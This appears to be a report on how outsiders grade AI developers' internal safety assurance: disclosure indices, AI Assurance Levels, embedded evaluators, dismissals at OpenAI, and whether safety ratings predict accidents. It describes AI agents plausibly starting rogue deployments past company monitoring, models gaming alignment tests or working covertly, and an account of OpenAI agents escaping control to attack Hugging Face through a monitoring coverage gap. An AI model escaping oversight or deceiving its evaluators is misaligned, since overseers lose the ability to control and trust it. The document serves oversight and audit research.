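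Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish specifics. Lily Li, a lawyer who founded the firm Metaverse Law, told reporters that a company that breaks an overly specific public commitment could face claims of misleading advertising. Stelling and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Developers therefore take on more legal risk when they make the precise commitments that graders reward. Publishing specifics can also weaken security, because knowing an alarm threshold could help an attacker stay below it.

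These drawbacks of disclosure weaken the inference that a silent company must have something to hide, because Paul Milgrom's argument about withheld information works only when disclosure has no drawbacks. However, a company can publish some parts of a containment plan at little risk. For example, the job title of the person who can shut down a model would be almost useless to an attacker.

Guidelight replies that it measured how far outsiders can verify a company's policies and controls from what the company discloses, and that it never claimed companies without public documents have no internal measures. For example, a hospital deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its records cannot rely on a plan, however good, that it has never seen.

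Outsiders should not assume that the private controls exist, either. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written with senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". This is a general remark, not an audit of any one company, so it cannot establish whether Google has a containment plan, but it is a reason not to give companies the benefit of the doubt.

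Giving Google a zero for an unpublished containment plan is fair if the grade measures whether the public has grounds to rely on Google's containment, but not if it measures whether Google could contain a dangerous model, because nobody outside the company knows that. A single grade cannot measure both, and readers will usually take it as a measure of Google's ability to contain a model.

The security of model weights is the hardest area to grade from public documents, because developers have especially good reasons not to describe their defences. Companies received unusually poor marks for it when researchers scored the White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute chose not to grade investment in weight security, since companies rarely disclose it. This avoids marking down well-defended companies for keeping their defences private, but it leaves one of the most important safeguards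 out of the index.

Graders could improve on both approaches by recording why the evidence is missing. A company's statement that it has a plan and has used it is weaker evidence than a published plan, but stronger than declining to say. OpenAI's answer to Guidelight would count as such a statement, while Meta's would count as declining to say. A sceptical reader could still give no credit for either.

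The index's survey does not help a company get credit for a confidential control, because the institute publishes the answers in full. The company needs an assessor who can inspect the control and report on it without revealing how it works, as METR partly did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. New laws also force some disclosure. Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require large developers to maintain a technical means of shutting models down in an emergency, but outsiders would still need to know whether anyone had tested it.

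### What an internal auditor would add to the grade

These exercises mostly measure how much evidence of safety practice a company has published, and very little of that evidence concerns internal checking. None of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about an internal audit function. The nearest, "Risk Governance", combines independent oversight with risk ownership, safety culture and disclosure. The Future of Life Institute advised Google DeepMind to establish an executive risk officer and independent audit, but the index has no separate grade for internal audit.

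Internal audit is one of 65 criteria in the framework evaluation. If all the criteria had equal weight, a company that went from zero to full marks on internal audit would gain about 1.5 percentage points overall. Guidelight gives more prominence to independent checks by including them among its six practices, but like the framework evaluation, it can credit only the checks that a company makes public.

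Suppose Larkfield spends a year fixing everything its outside assessor criticised. The board now sets the auditors' budget, and the auditors draw their own samples of agent logs and retest every repair before a manager can close the finding. If Larkfield publishes nothing about these changes, its grades from public documents won't change. A rival whose only change is to add one sentence about "independent internal audit" to its safety framework could score as well on that criterion as Microsoft did.

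## Assessments made with access inside AI developers

Assessors who can meet a company's internal auditors and see their records can learn far more than those who read only public documents. During 2026, several frontier developers gave outside assessors access to unreleased models, internal data and staff. The companies still chose the assessors and kept some control over what the public could read.

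### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much confidence it can support. At higher levels, auditors have access to more information, work over a longer period and accept fewer claims without verification.

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditors take on trust | Example of a conclusion they can support |
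|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; they send requests to the model as a customer's software would, read some internal documents and interview key staff | The company's own statements, largely at face value | In three weeks of tests, they found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new cyberattacks |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; they see part of the model's inner workings, samples of logs, safety documents and records of decisions, and interview staff across the company | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving them | They reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this model |
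| AAL-3, high | Several years; they have full access to all models, monitor continuously and can examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams add tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | That the hardware supply chain and the cryptographic tools are sound, and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to evade it |

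Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable when they wrote, as early pilots had already reached it. They thought AAL-2 could follow by the middle of 2026 if developers and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. With further investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Late 2027 looks optimistic for AAL-4, which they call infeasible today and which would probably need government involvement. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

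The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for anyone grading internal assurance. Auditors at AAL-1 can notice that a company's documents contradict its policy, while those at AAL-2 can find out whether staff follow the policy and whether the company showed them only its best test results. Auditors at either level could miss sophisticated fraud.

Accurate findings about part of a company can mislead readers who apply them to the whole. Two components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company can defend its public product well but leave the model's weights vulnerable to theft. Findings can also become outdated when the company changes a filter or adds a tool, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that each certificate list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changes.

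In a footnote, Brundage and colleagues say that internal audit functions alone are not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. A developer could therefore have excellent internal auditors and still have no AAL. Good internal auditors would make an outside audit easier, though, because they would already have records of tests that the outsiders could repeat.

Several of the 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would get more work if developers accepted the proposal. The scale is still useful because it makes auditors state what they did not check.

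### Two invented reports on agent monitoring

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, publishes a report by outside assessors that rates its agent monitoring at maturity level 4. The audit was at AAL-1. The assessors spent three weeks reading procedures, testing the model and interviewing the head of safety, who told them that the monitor covered every agent.

Westmere, another invented developer, publishes a report that rates its monitoring at level 3, after an audit at AAL-2. The assessors spent six months at the company. They built their own list of agents from its computing records and planted 200 unauthorised actions, of which the monitor flagged 170. They did not award level 4 because they found that weekend alarms went unanswered for hours.

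A hospital has better grounds for relying on Westmere's level 3 than on Larkfield's level 4, although it would choose Larkfield if it compared only the levels. Larkfield's assessors established little more than that the company describes a level 4 practice. If the monitor leaves out the agents that researchers run, the true level might be 2, and the assessors did nothing that would have revealed this. Westmere's level could also be wrong, because the sample may have missed something, but that would take a much more unusual mistake.

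An AAL rates how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. A company might advertise "we passed an AAL-2 audit" in the hope that customers take it as praise, so a report should always give the maturity rating alongside the AAL. It should give both for each component, because the same assessors may have read the board's minutes themselves, which is good evidence on independence, but taken the security team's word about the logs.

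### METR's pilot at four companies

In February 2026 METR began a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, which decided what non-public details could be disclosed. METR then wrote the public report. The assessment covered whatever each company was running between 16 February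 and 16 March and was not tied to a product release, so it could include models that the public might never see.

METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try to do it) and opportunity (whether they would get past the company's safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. This implies that METR did not think the companies' internal oversight was strong enough to rule out a small rogue deployment. METR expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In a separate three-week test, a METR staff member found several new weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security.

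The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They did have other ways to influence it:

- A company could leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left.
- A company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
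- All four received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell from the report which of the four had the best monitoring. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

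The most serious of these limits is that a company could leave without the public knowing. Suppose six companies had joined, and the two with the weakest monitoring had left after seeing their private reports. Every statement about the remaining four could be accurate, and readers would still think better of the industry than they should. There is no sign that this happened, but under the rules readers would not have known if it had. Naming the participants before the work starts would solve the problem, although fewer companies might then agree to take part.

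The pilot falls between the first two levels of the AAL scale. It looked at whole companies, as AAL-2 audits do, but it was short and relied heavily on information the companies supplied.

### Pledges and an accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by NPR. At the end of September Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

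The promise settles only one of the four main terms, independence, and does so in a single word. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, lists what remained open: who would pay the evaluators, how much access they would get and to whom they would report. A company could therefore keep its promise with a three-week audit at AAL-1, or with something weaker. Like Commitment 8 of the EU code, the accord leaves the company to decide how much outside assurance is appropriate.

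State laws could set terms that the companies would not set for themselves. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 all concern outside checks on AI. In early versions of the California bills, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

Approval and enrolment mainly affect who may audit. They could keep out unqualified firms, and a public register would make it easier to notice an auditor with a bad record. But a developer could still hire the most lenient auditor on the list unless the law also covered how auditors are appointed. A licensed auditor with no legal right to see logs would also have to negotiate for access to them.

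### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dispute that followed was largely about how employees may talk to outside assessors.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he was told verbally, with no details and nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

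Balesni gave a similar account, saying he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in a joint letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang told her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

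OpenAI rejected this version. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a statement in which the company's research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that they appreciated the three researchers' work. They agreed with the letter that developers must preserve the ability to monitor their models. They did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, saying that employment matters are generally private. Balesni had invited the company to put its specific concerns in writing and predicted that it would not.

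Outsiders cannot settle this from the public statements. An employee and a manager may sincerely disagree about whether a conversation was part of the job or broke a rule. KJZZ reports that Balesni worried OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR. OpenAI has not done so so far, and in November it chose METR as one of its embedded assessors.

The effect on other employees matters for any audit above AAL-1, because auditors rely on interviews to learn how managers make decisions in practice. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If even a few of them keep quiet, the auditors may hear only the official version, whoever is right about the dismissals. A written rule about what staff may tell an assessor would let employees know the limits in advance and give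 the company something to point to if it later alleged a breach.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the team's six members received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

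Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says that evaluators need four things:

- the expertise to notice when a test fails, for example because a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims
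- independence, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally
- enough access to learn how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work
- freedom to publish

Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

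Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic cannot veto its findings but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms appear to be the result of hard bargaining. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, though a source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff and timely publication.

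Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank does not choose them. Anthropic chose METR and decides who moves up a tier.

Employee-like access goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, which requires full access to every model and the authority to examine any area of concern. The excluded subjects may not matter much for a review of agent monitoring, for example, but METR would have to say so if they did.

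### What METR could publish in November

Two reports of 5 November 2026 show how such terms can work in practice. They came from an earlier project, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described as separate from the embedded evaluators. Over about eleven weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the increase.

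Readers have to take most of this on METR's word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its top-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it have no way to argue for a different one from METR's.

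McCandlish accepted this criticism. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote "We redacted a lot" and conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by arguing that details of what was driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone worried about the pace of AI, but it would also justify withholding the evidence that outsiders most need. It therefore matters that METR had the right to disclose the redactions. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

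The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewed a claim that Anthropic had made publicly. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR read both the public report and a private version, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97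 from one of the company's indicators.

The public sentence was true, because 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have given a grader working only from public documents the wrong impression, with no way to discover the mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists comparing public documents with private ones among the checks for the highest assurance levels, but the comparison needs no special technology. Internal auditors could do it before every publication, and it would be a good test for the coverage component of the illustrative scale.

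Outside review can also lead a company to revise what it publishes. METR had examined the same part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version and promised another review if the changes affected its opinion.

Access does not help much if nobody knows how to measure the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in her own name, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She argues that companies rarely make structured claims that somebody could confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to game such tests. An auditor could then reproduce the company's result, as AAL-2 requires,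 and learn nothing about whether the model is safe.

Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because a field that relies on a few people's private judgement cannot develop standards. Her argument is strongest for dangerous capabilities and loss of control, the areas Anthropic redacted most heavily. It is weaker for simpler matters of internal assurance that an assessor can check without new scientific methods, such as whether the head of audit can meet the board alone.

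### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

OpenAI's November agreements were with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the main terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, the assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months and test four claims: that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. This is a better starting point than a general promise of safety because testing could show each claim to be false. Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it could not assess.

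METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A rule on independence should require both parties to disclose such an offer, even though an assessor that turned one down may be very independent.

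An unusual term bars Apollo from publishing anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour and misunderstanding, but it also weakens interviews as evidence of how people behaved when nobody was keeping a record, which is what interviews reveal best. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed a warning in a corridor, Apollo probably could not report it.

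| Arrangement | Access | Publication | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | Internal models, their raw reasoning and non-public information from the company | No company approval of the public report, but a company could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself |
| Anthropic, first tier | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs approval | Anything, by refusing approval |
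| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed | Redactions that the evaluator can publicly dispute |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's, with three exclusions | No approval needed | Narrow categories defined in advance |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Two reports | Confidential information, and staff statements that nobody has confirmed |

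OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible. He argues that they do not fulfil Altman's September pledge, which he understands as a promise of employee-level access. He has a good case on the published terms, because access to selected material for a selected purpose is narrower than METR's access at Anthropic. But the two companies were only weeks into their arrangements, and OpenAI calls this a first phase.

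### Who pays, and who is available

METR is funded by donations. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, although developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models.

An assessor that refuses fees removes one conflict of interest but still depends on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on an audit's results, but add that auditors may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. METR's account of its pilot shows that this worry is realistic even for an organisation that takes no money. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own assessors, as industrial plants in Gujarat did before the reform there.

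Donors may also lose interest, and they don't have to fund assessments of every company. According to Formosa Deportiva, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model. Audits cost little by the industry's standards. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. By that estimate, one AAL-2 audit at each of a dozen developers would cost at least $12 million.

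Staffing these assessments may be harder than funding them. If a dozen developers each had one assessment a year from a team like Apollo's, with six people working for four months, the work would take 288 person-months a year, or 24 people working full time. Each assessment would cover only a narrow set of questions. AAL-2 also calls for specialists in security, biology and corporate governance, and AAL-3 calls for teams that stay for years. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits.

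Many experts who could join these assessments have a financial interest in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that excluding everyone who holds equity in a frontier developer could leave too few qualified auditors. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose any they hold.

Scarcity also concentrates the work at METR, which now has teams or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI and ran the pilot at Google and Meta. If its methods have a blind spot, the assessments of all four companies may share it. A second organisation could check for this by repeating part of METR's work at one of the companies, but that company would first have to give it access.

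## Whether higher grades go with fewer failures

Predictive validity is the degree to which higher scores go with better outcomes later. A hospital that wants to use a developer's agents, for example, needs to know whether companies at level 4 have fewer accidents than companies at level 2, even if an outside assessor with good access has confirmed that the developer is at level 4. A scale can lack predictive validity even when every assessor applies it in the same way, because the practices that raise a score may not improve outcomes.

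### How to test a scale against failures

Researchers would first grade a group of companies and decide which events count as failures, then record the failures that follow. Whoever counts them should use the same method at every company and not know the grades. Large companies have more chances to fail, so researchers have to divide each count by a measure of exposure, such as hours worked or agent sessions run. If companies at level 4 have two failures per million sessions and companies at level 2 have four, the ratio of the rates is 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the grades do not predict failure rates.

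A test of whether higher grades go with fewer failures must use grades given before the failures, because companies often improve their controls after an accident. The grades must also exclude the company's accident record. If past accidents lower a grade, it will seem to predict accidents when it partly reflects ones that already happened.

Even a ratio well below 1 does not prove that the practices on the scale prevented any failures. A rich company may have both better auditors and better engineers, and the engineers may be the reason it fails less often. Wealth would then be a confounder, affecting both the grade and the outcome. A developer should consider this when deciding whether to pay to move from level 3 to level 4, though a customer choosing a supplier may not care why higher grades go with fewer failures.

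### Process maturity and software defects

The Capability Maturity Model for software has some of the most encouraging results. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 software products from one large IT firm and found that those developed at higher maturity levels were of higher quality. Reaching those levels took extra work, but the study found that having fewer defects to repair saved even more, so the firm finished products sooner and with less effort overall.

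Studying a single firm removes some confounders but reveals little about other firms. If the more mature products were also the later ones, better tools and more experienced programmers could explain part of the improvement.

Later studies have similar limits. Harter and Slaughter used 12 years of records to follow software quality from development through to everyday use, but again in one division of one company. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects in four organisations and found that high maturity weakened the influence of most factors previously thought to affect effort, quality and development time. But all 37 projects were at level 5, so the study could not compare them with projects at level 3.

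The link between higher grades and fewer failures may also be weaker across the industry than within a firm that took the model seriously. Critics complained that some companies bought their ratings from lenient appraisers. If they did, those ratings would be of little use for predicting failures.

### Star ratings and deaths in South Africa

South African mines competed for safety ratings of up to five stars under several systems. In each system, auditors awarded the stars after checking a mine against long lists of requirements. H. S. Eisner and J.-P. Leger compared gold mines' star ratings with their accident rates and found no correlation, according to Hedlund (2014) in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*.

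A companion paper, *Safety in South African mines* (Eisner and Leger, 1988), found that injury rates had dropped rapidly over a decade while death rates underground stayed the same. They saw no evidence that greater safety explained the drop. Minor injuries are much easier to leave out of the records than deaths, and Eisner and Leger suspected that the star scheme had encouraged mines to omit them. In *Discussion*, Wagner (1988) replied for the Chamber of Mines, the industry's association. He objected that the paper portrayed the industry as caring little about its workers and could give casual readers the impression of deliberate misinformation.

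Hedlund objects to the finding on stars because most of the mines had four or five stars by then, which left few poorly rated mines to compare them with. A test on such data will probably find no difference even if mines with more stars are safer. He makes the same criticism of a 1991 study by Stephen Guastello, which also found no effect.

In 1994 a government inquiry heard that about 80% of South African mines had four or five stars. The Leon Commission's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into Safety and Health* (1995) lists three disasters at such mines:

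| Mine | Year | Stars | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hlobane Colliery | 1983 | 4 | 68 |
| Kinross | 1986 | 5 | 177 |
| Middelbult Colliery | 1993 | 5 | 53 |

These cases helped to discredit the stars, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. If 80% of mines had four or five stars and the stars had no relation to disaster risk, all three disasters would happen at such mines about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Also, the counsel for the mineworkers' union who raised these cases had good reason to choose striking ones. The disasters show that a mine with five stars could still have a catastrophe, but not whether the stars made one less likely.

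The Leon Commission's better argument was based on the industry's overall record. Over ten years, 6,817 people had died in mines, and the commission could see no effect of the rating systems on the general level of deaths and serious injuries. It also heard that auditors could not make unannounced visits, and that many people believed managers put everything in order before an audit. It found no basis for encouraging mines to adopt the systems.

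### A second test, in factories

Hedlund tested one of these systems again, this time in manufacturing. The National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) had rated 399 manufacturing companies at least once between 1997 and 1999, and 234 of them returned usable questionnaires. He counted only deaths and permanently disabling injuries, such as the loss of a limb, because companies find these harder to hide. The rates below are per 10,000 workers per year:

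| Rating | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stars or fewer | 1.19 | 10.0 |
| 4 stars | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 5 stars | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| NOSCAR, an elite award above 5 stars | 0 | 2.43 |
| All South African manufacturing | 1.28 | 18.15 |

Injury rates generally fall as star ratings rise, though not at every step. Together, the rated companies had 107 disabling injuries, about a quarter of the 419 that the national rate would predict. The result for deaths was much less clear. The companies had 29 deaths against an expected 37.6, a gap that chance would produce about 9% of the time, or 16% if some companies forgot to report deaths on the road. Hedlund concludes that the stars are a "sound although imperfect" predictor of injury rates.

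The zero in the table is due in large part to the award's rules. Only companies with no deaths could compete for a NOSCAR, and a company lost the award if it stopped meeting the conditions. Ordinary stars also depended partly on injuries. A fifth star required a score of at least 91% for safety practices and no more than one lost-time injury per 200,000 hours worked, usually over the previous year. Comparing the practice score alone with later deaths would have been a much fairer test.

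Companies could also drop out after an accident. About a third of those in the survey did not report a full three years of audits. Many had innocent reasons, such as a merger or a move, but in related research Hedlund describes a safety officer who hid two contractors' deaths from the auditors by letting the company's rating lapse. Hedlund filled the gaps with ratings from neighbouring years, so a five-star company with a death in an unrated year still counted as five-star. Using only the rated years would have missed that death and made high ratings look more closely linked to safety than they were.

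Most respondents disagreed that they could hide a sensitive safety issue from an auditor. Those who thought they could had worse attitudes to safety, but their star ratings were not clearly lower. Hedlund takes this as some evidence that they could hide such issues.

### Scales that nobody has compared with accidents

Other safety scales have had even less testing. "Safety culture" models grade how seriously an organisation's staff and managers take safety, often from "pathological" at the bottom to "generative" at the top. Goncalves Filho and Waterson's *Maturity Models and Safety Culture* reviewed 41 publications on such models, mostly from healthcare, construction, and oil and gas. Of these, 33 described the development of a model, and only four were mainly about applying one.

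Eighteen of the publications, or 44%, reported no check of reliability or validity. Eleven assessed reliability, for example by calculating whether answers to the items on a questionnaire were consistent. Fourteen checked, among other things, whether the model looked right to employees. None of the four kinds of validity the review looked for involves accidents. Goncalves Filho and Waterson say the correlation between maturity scores and safety outcomes can be studied, but they leave it to future research.

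They also partly defend the models, because employees who meet to discuss which level their company has reached may learn something useful even if the level itself is unreliable. This is a good reason for a developer to hold such meetings, but not for outsiders to trust the resulting level.

### Internal audit and misconduct by managers

Research on internal audit is closer to the subject of this report, although the failures it counts are financial. One of them is earnings management, in which managers use accounting choices to make profits look the way they want. In *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009) used previously unavailable data to investigate whether companies with better internal audit do less of it. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* cites their study as an example of earlier evidence that is weaker than intuition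 would suggest.

It proposes that researchers consider competence and independence together, because auditors have to be able to find a problem and also willing to insist on fixing it. A maturity scale that averages the two could fail to predict outcomes even if it measured both perfectly. Suppose one audit department finds every problem but reports only 30% of them to the board, while another finds 60% and reports 60% of what it finds. The first department has the higher average, 65% to 60%, but its board hears about 30% of all problems, while the other board hears about 36%.

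Ege (2013) found a clearer link. In his doctoral research at the University of Texas, managers were less likely to commit misconduct at companies with higher scores for internal audit quality, even after he allowed for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. He also found signs that companies made their audit staff more competent after misconduct came to light. Someone grading those companies a year later would find good auditors at companies with a bad record, and might wrongly conclude that audit quality made no difference.

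How researchers measure audit quality also matters. In *Internal audit quality and earnings management*, Ismael and Kamel (2021) relied on self-assessments from 115 questionnaires answered by heads of internal audit at British listed companies.

### Why disasters are harder to predict than defects

The more encouraging results concern common events, partly because a change in their number is easier to distinguish from chance. When events happen independently, their number typically varies by roughly the square root of the expected number. A product expected to have 400 defects will usually have between 380 and 420, so a process that removes a quarter of them produces a visible drop. An industry that averages four disasters a decade could easily have two or six in a given decade without any change in safety.

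Serious failures may also have different causes from less serious ones. A checklist can make thousands of small tasks more reliable but do little to prevent an unusual combination of faults. Rated factories in South Africa had far fewer disabling injuries than the national average but only slightly fewer deaths. Hedlund suggests that fatal accidents may have different causes, but he also says the national statistics may be inaccurate.

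A software team could similarly remove hundreds of trivial defects and leave the one that matters. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter argue for studying the most severe errors separately. They cite the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, when an alarm system failure at an Ohio control centre slowed the response.

At an AI developer, a monitor that catches most minor rule-breaking by agents would quickly build up a good record, but it might still miss a rare, coordinated attack.

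### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes. For anyone interested in internal assurance, the most important fact is the order in which people found out:

| | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Date | 11–13 July 2026 |
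| First public report | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| Discovery by OpenAI | On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |
| Disclosure by OpenAI | 21 July |
| Detailed reports | 26 August |
| Earlier safety documents | OpenAI's framework called for strong safeguards before wide internal use of models with "High" cyber capability; METR had warned that agents at four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment |
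| Assurance step that failed | Coverage: OpenAI's monitoring left out some runs in which models could use tools |

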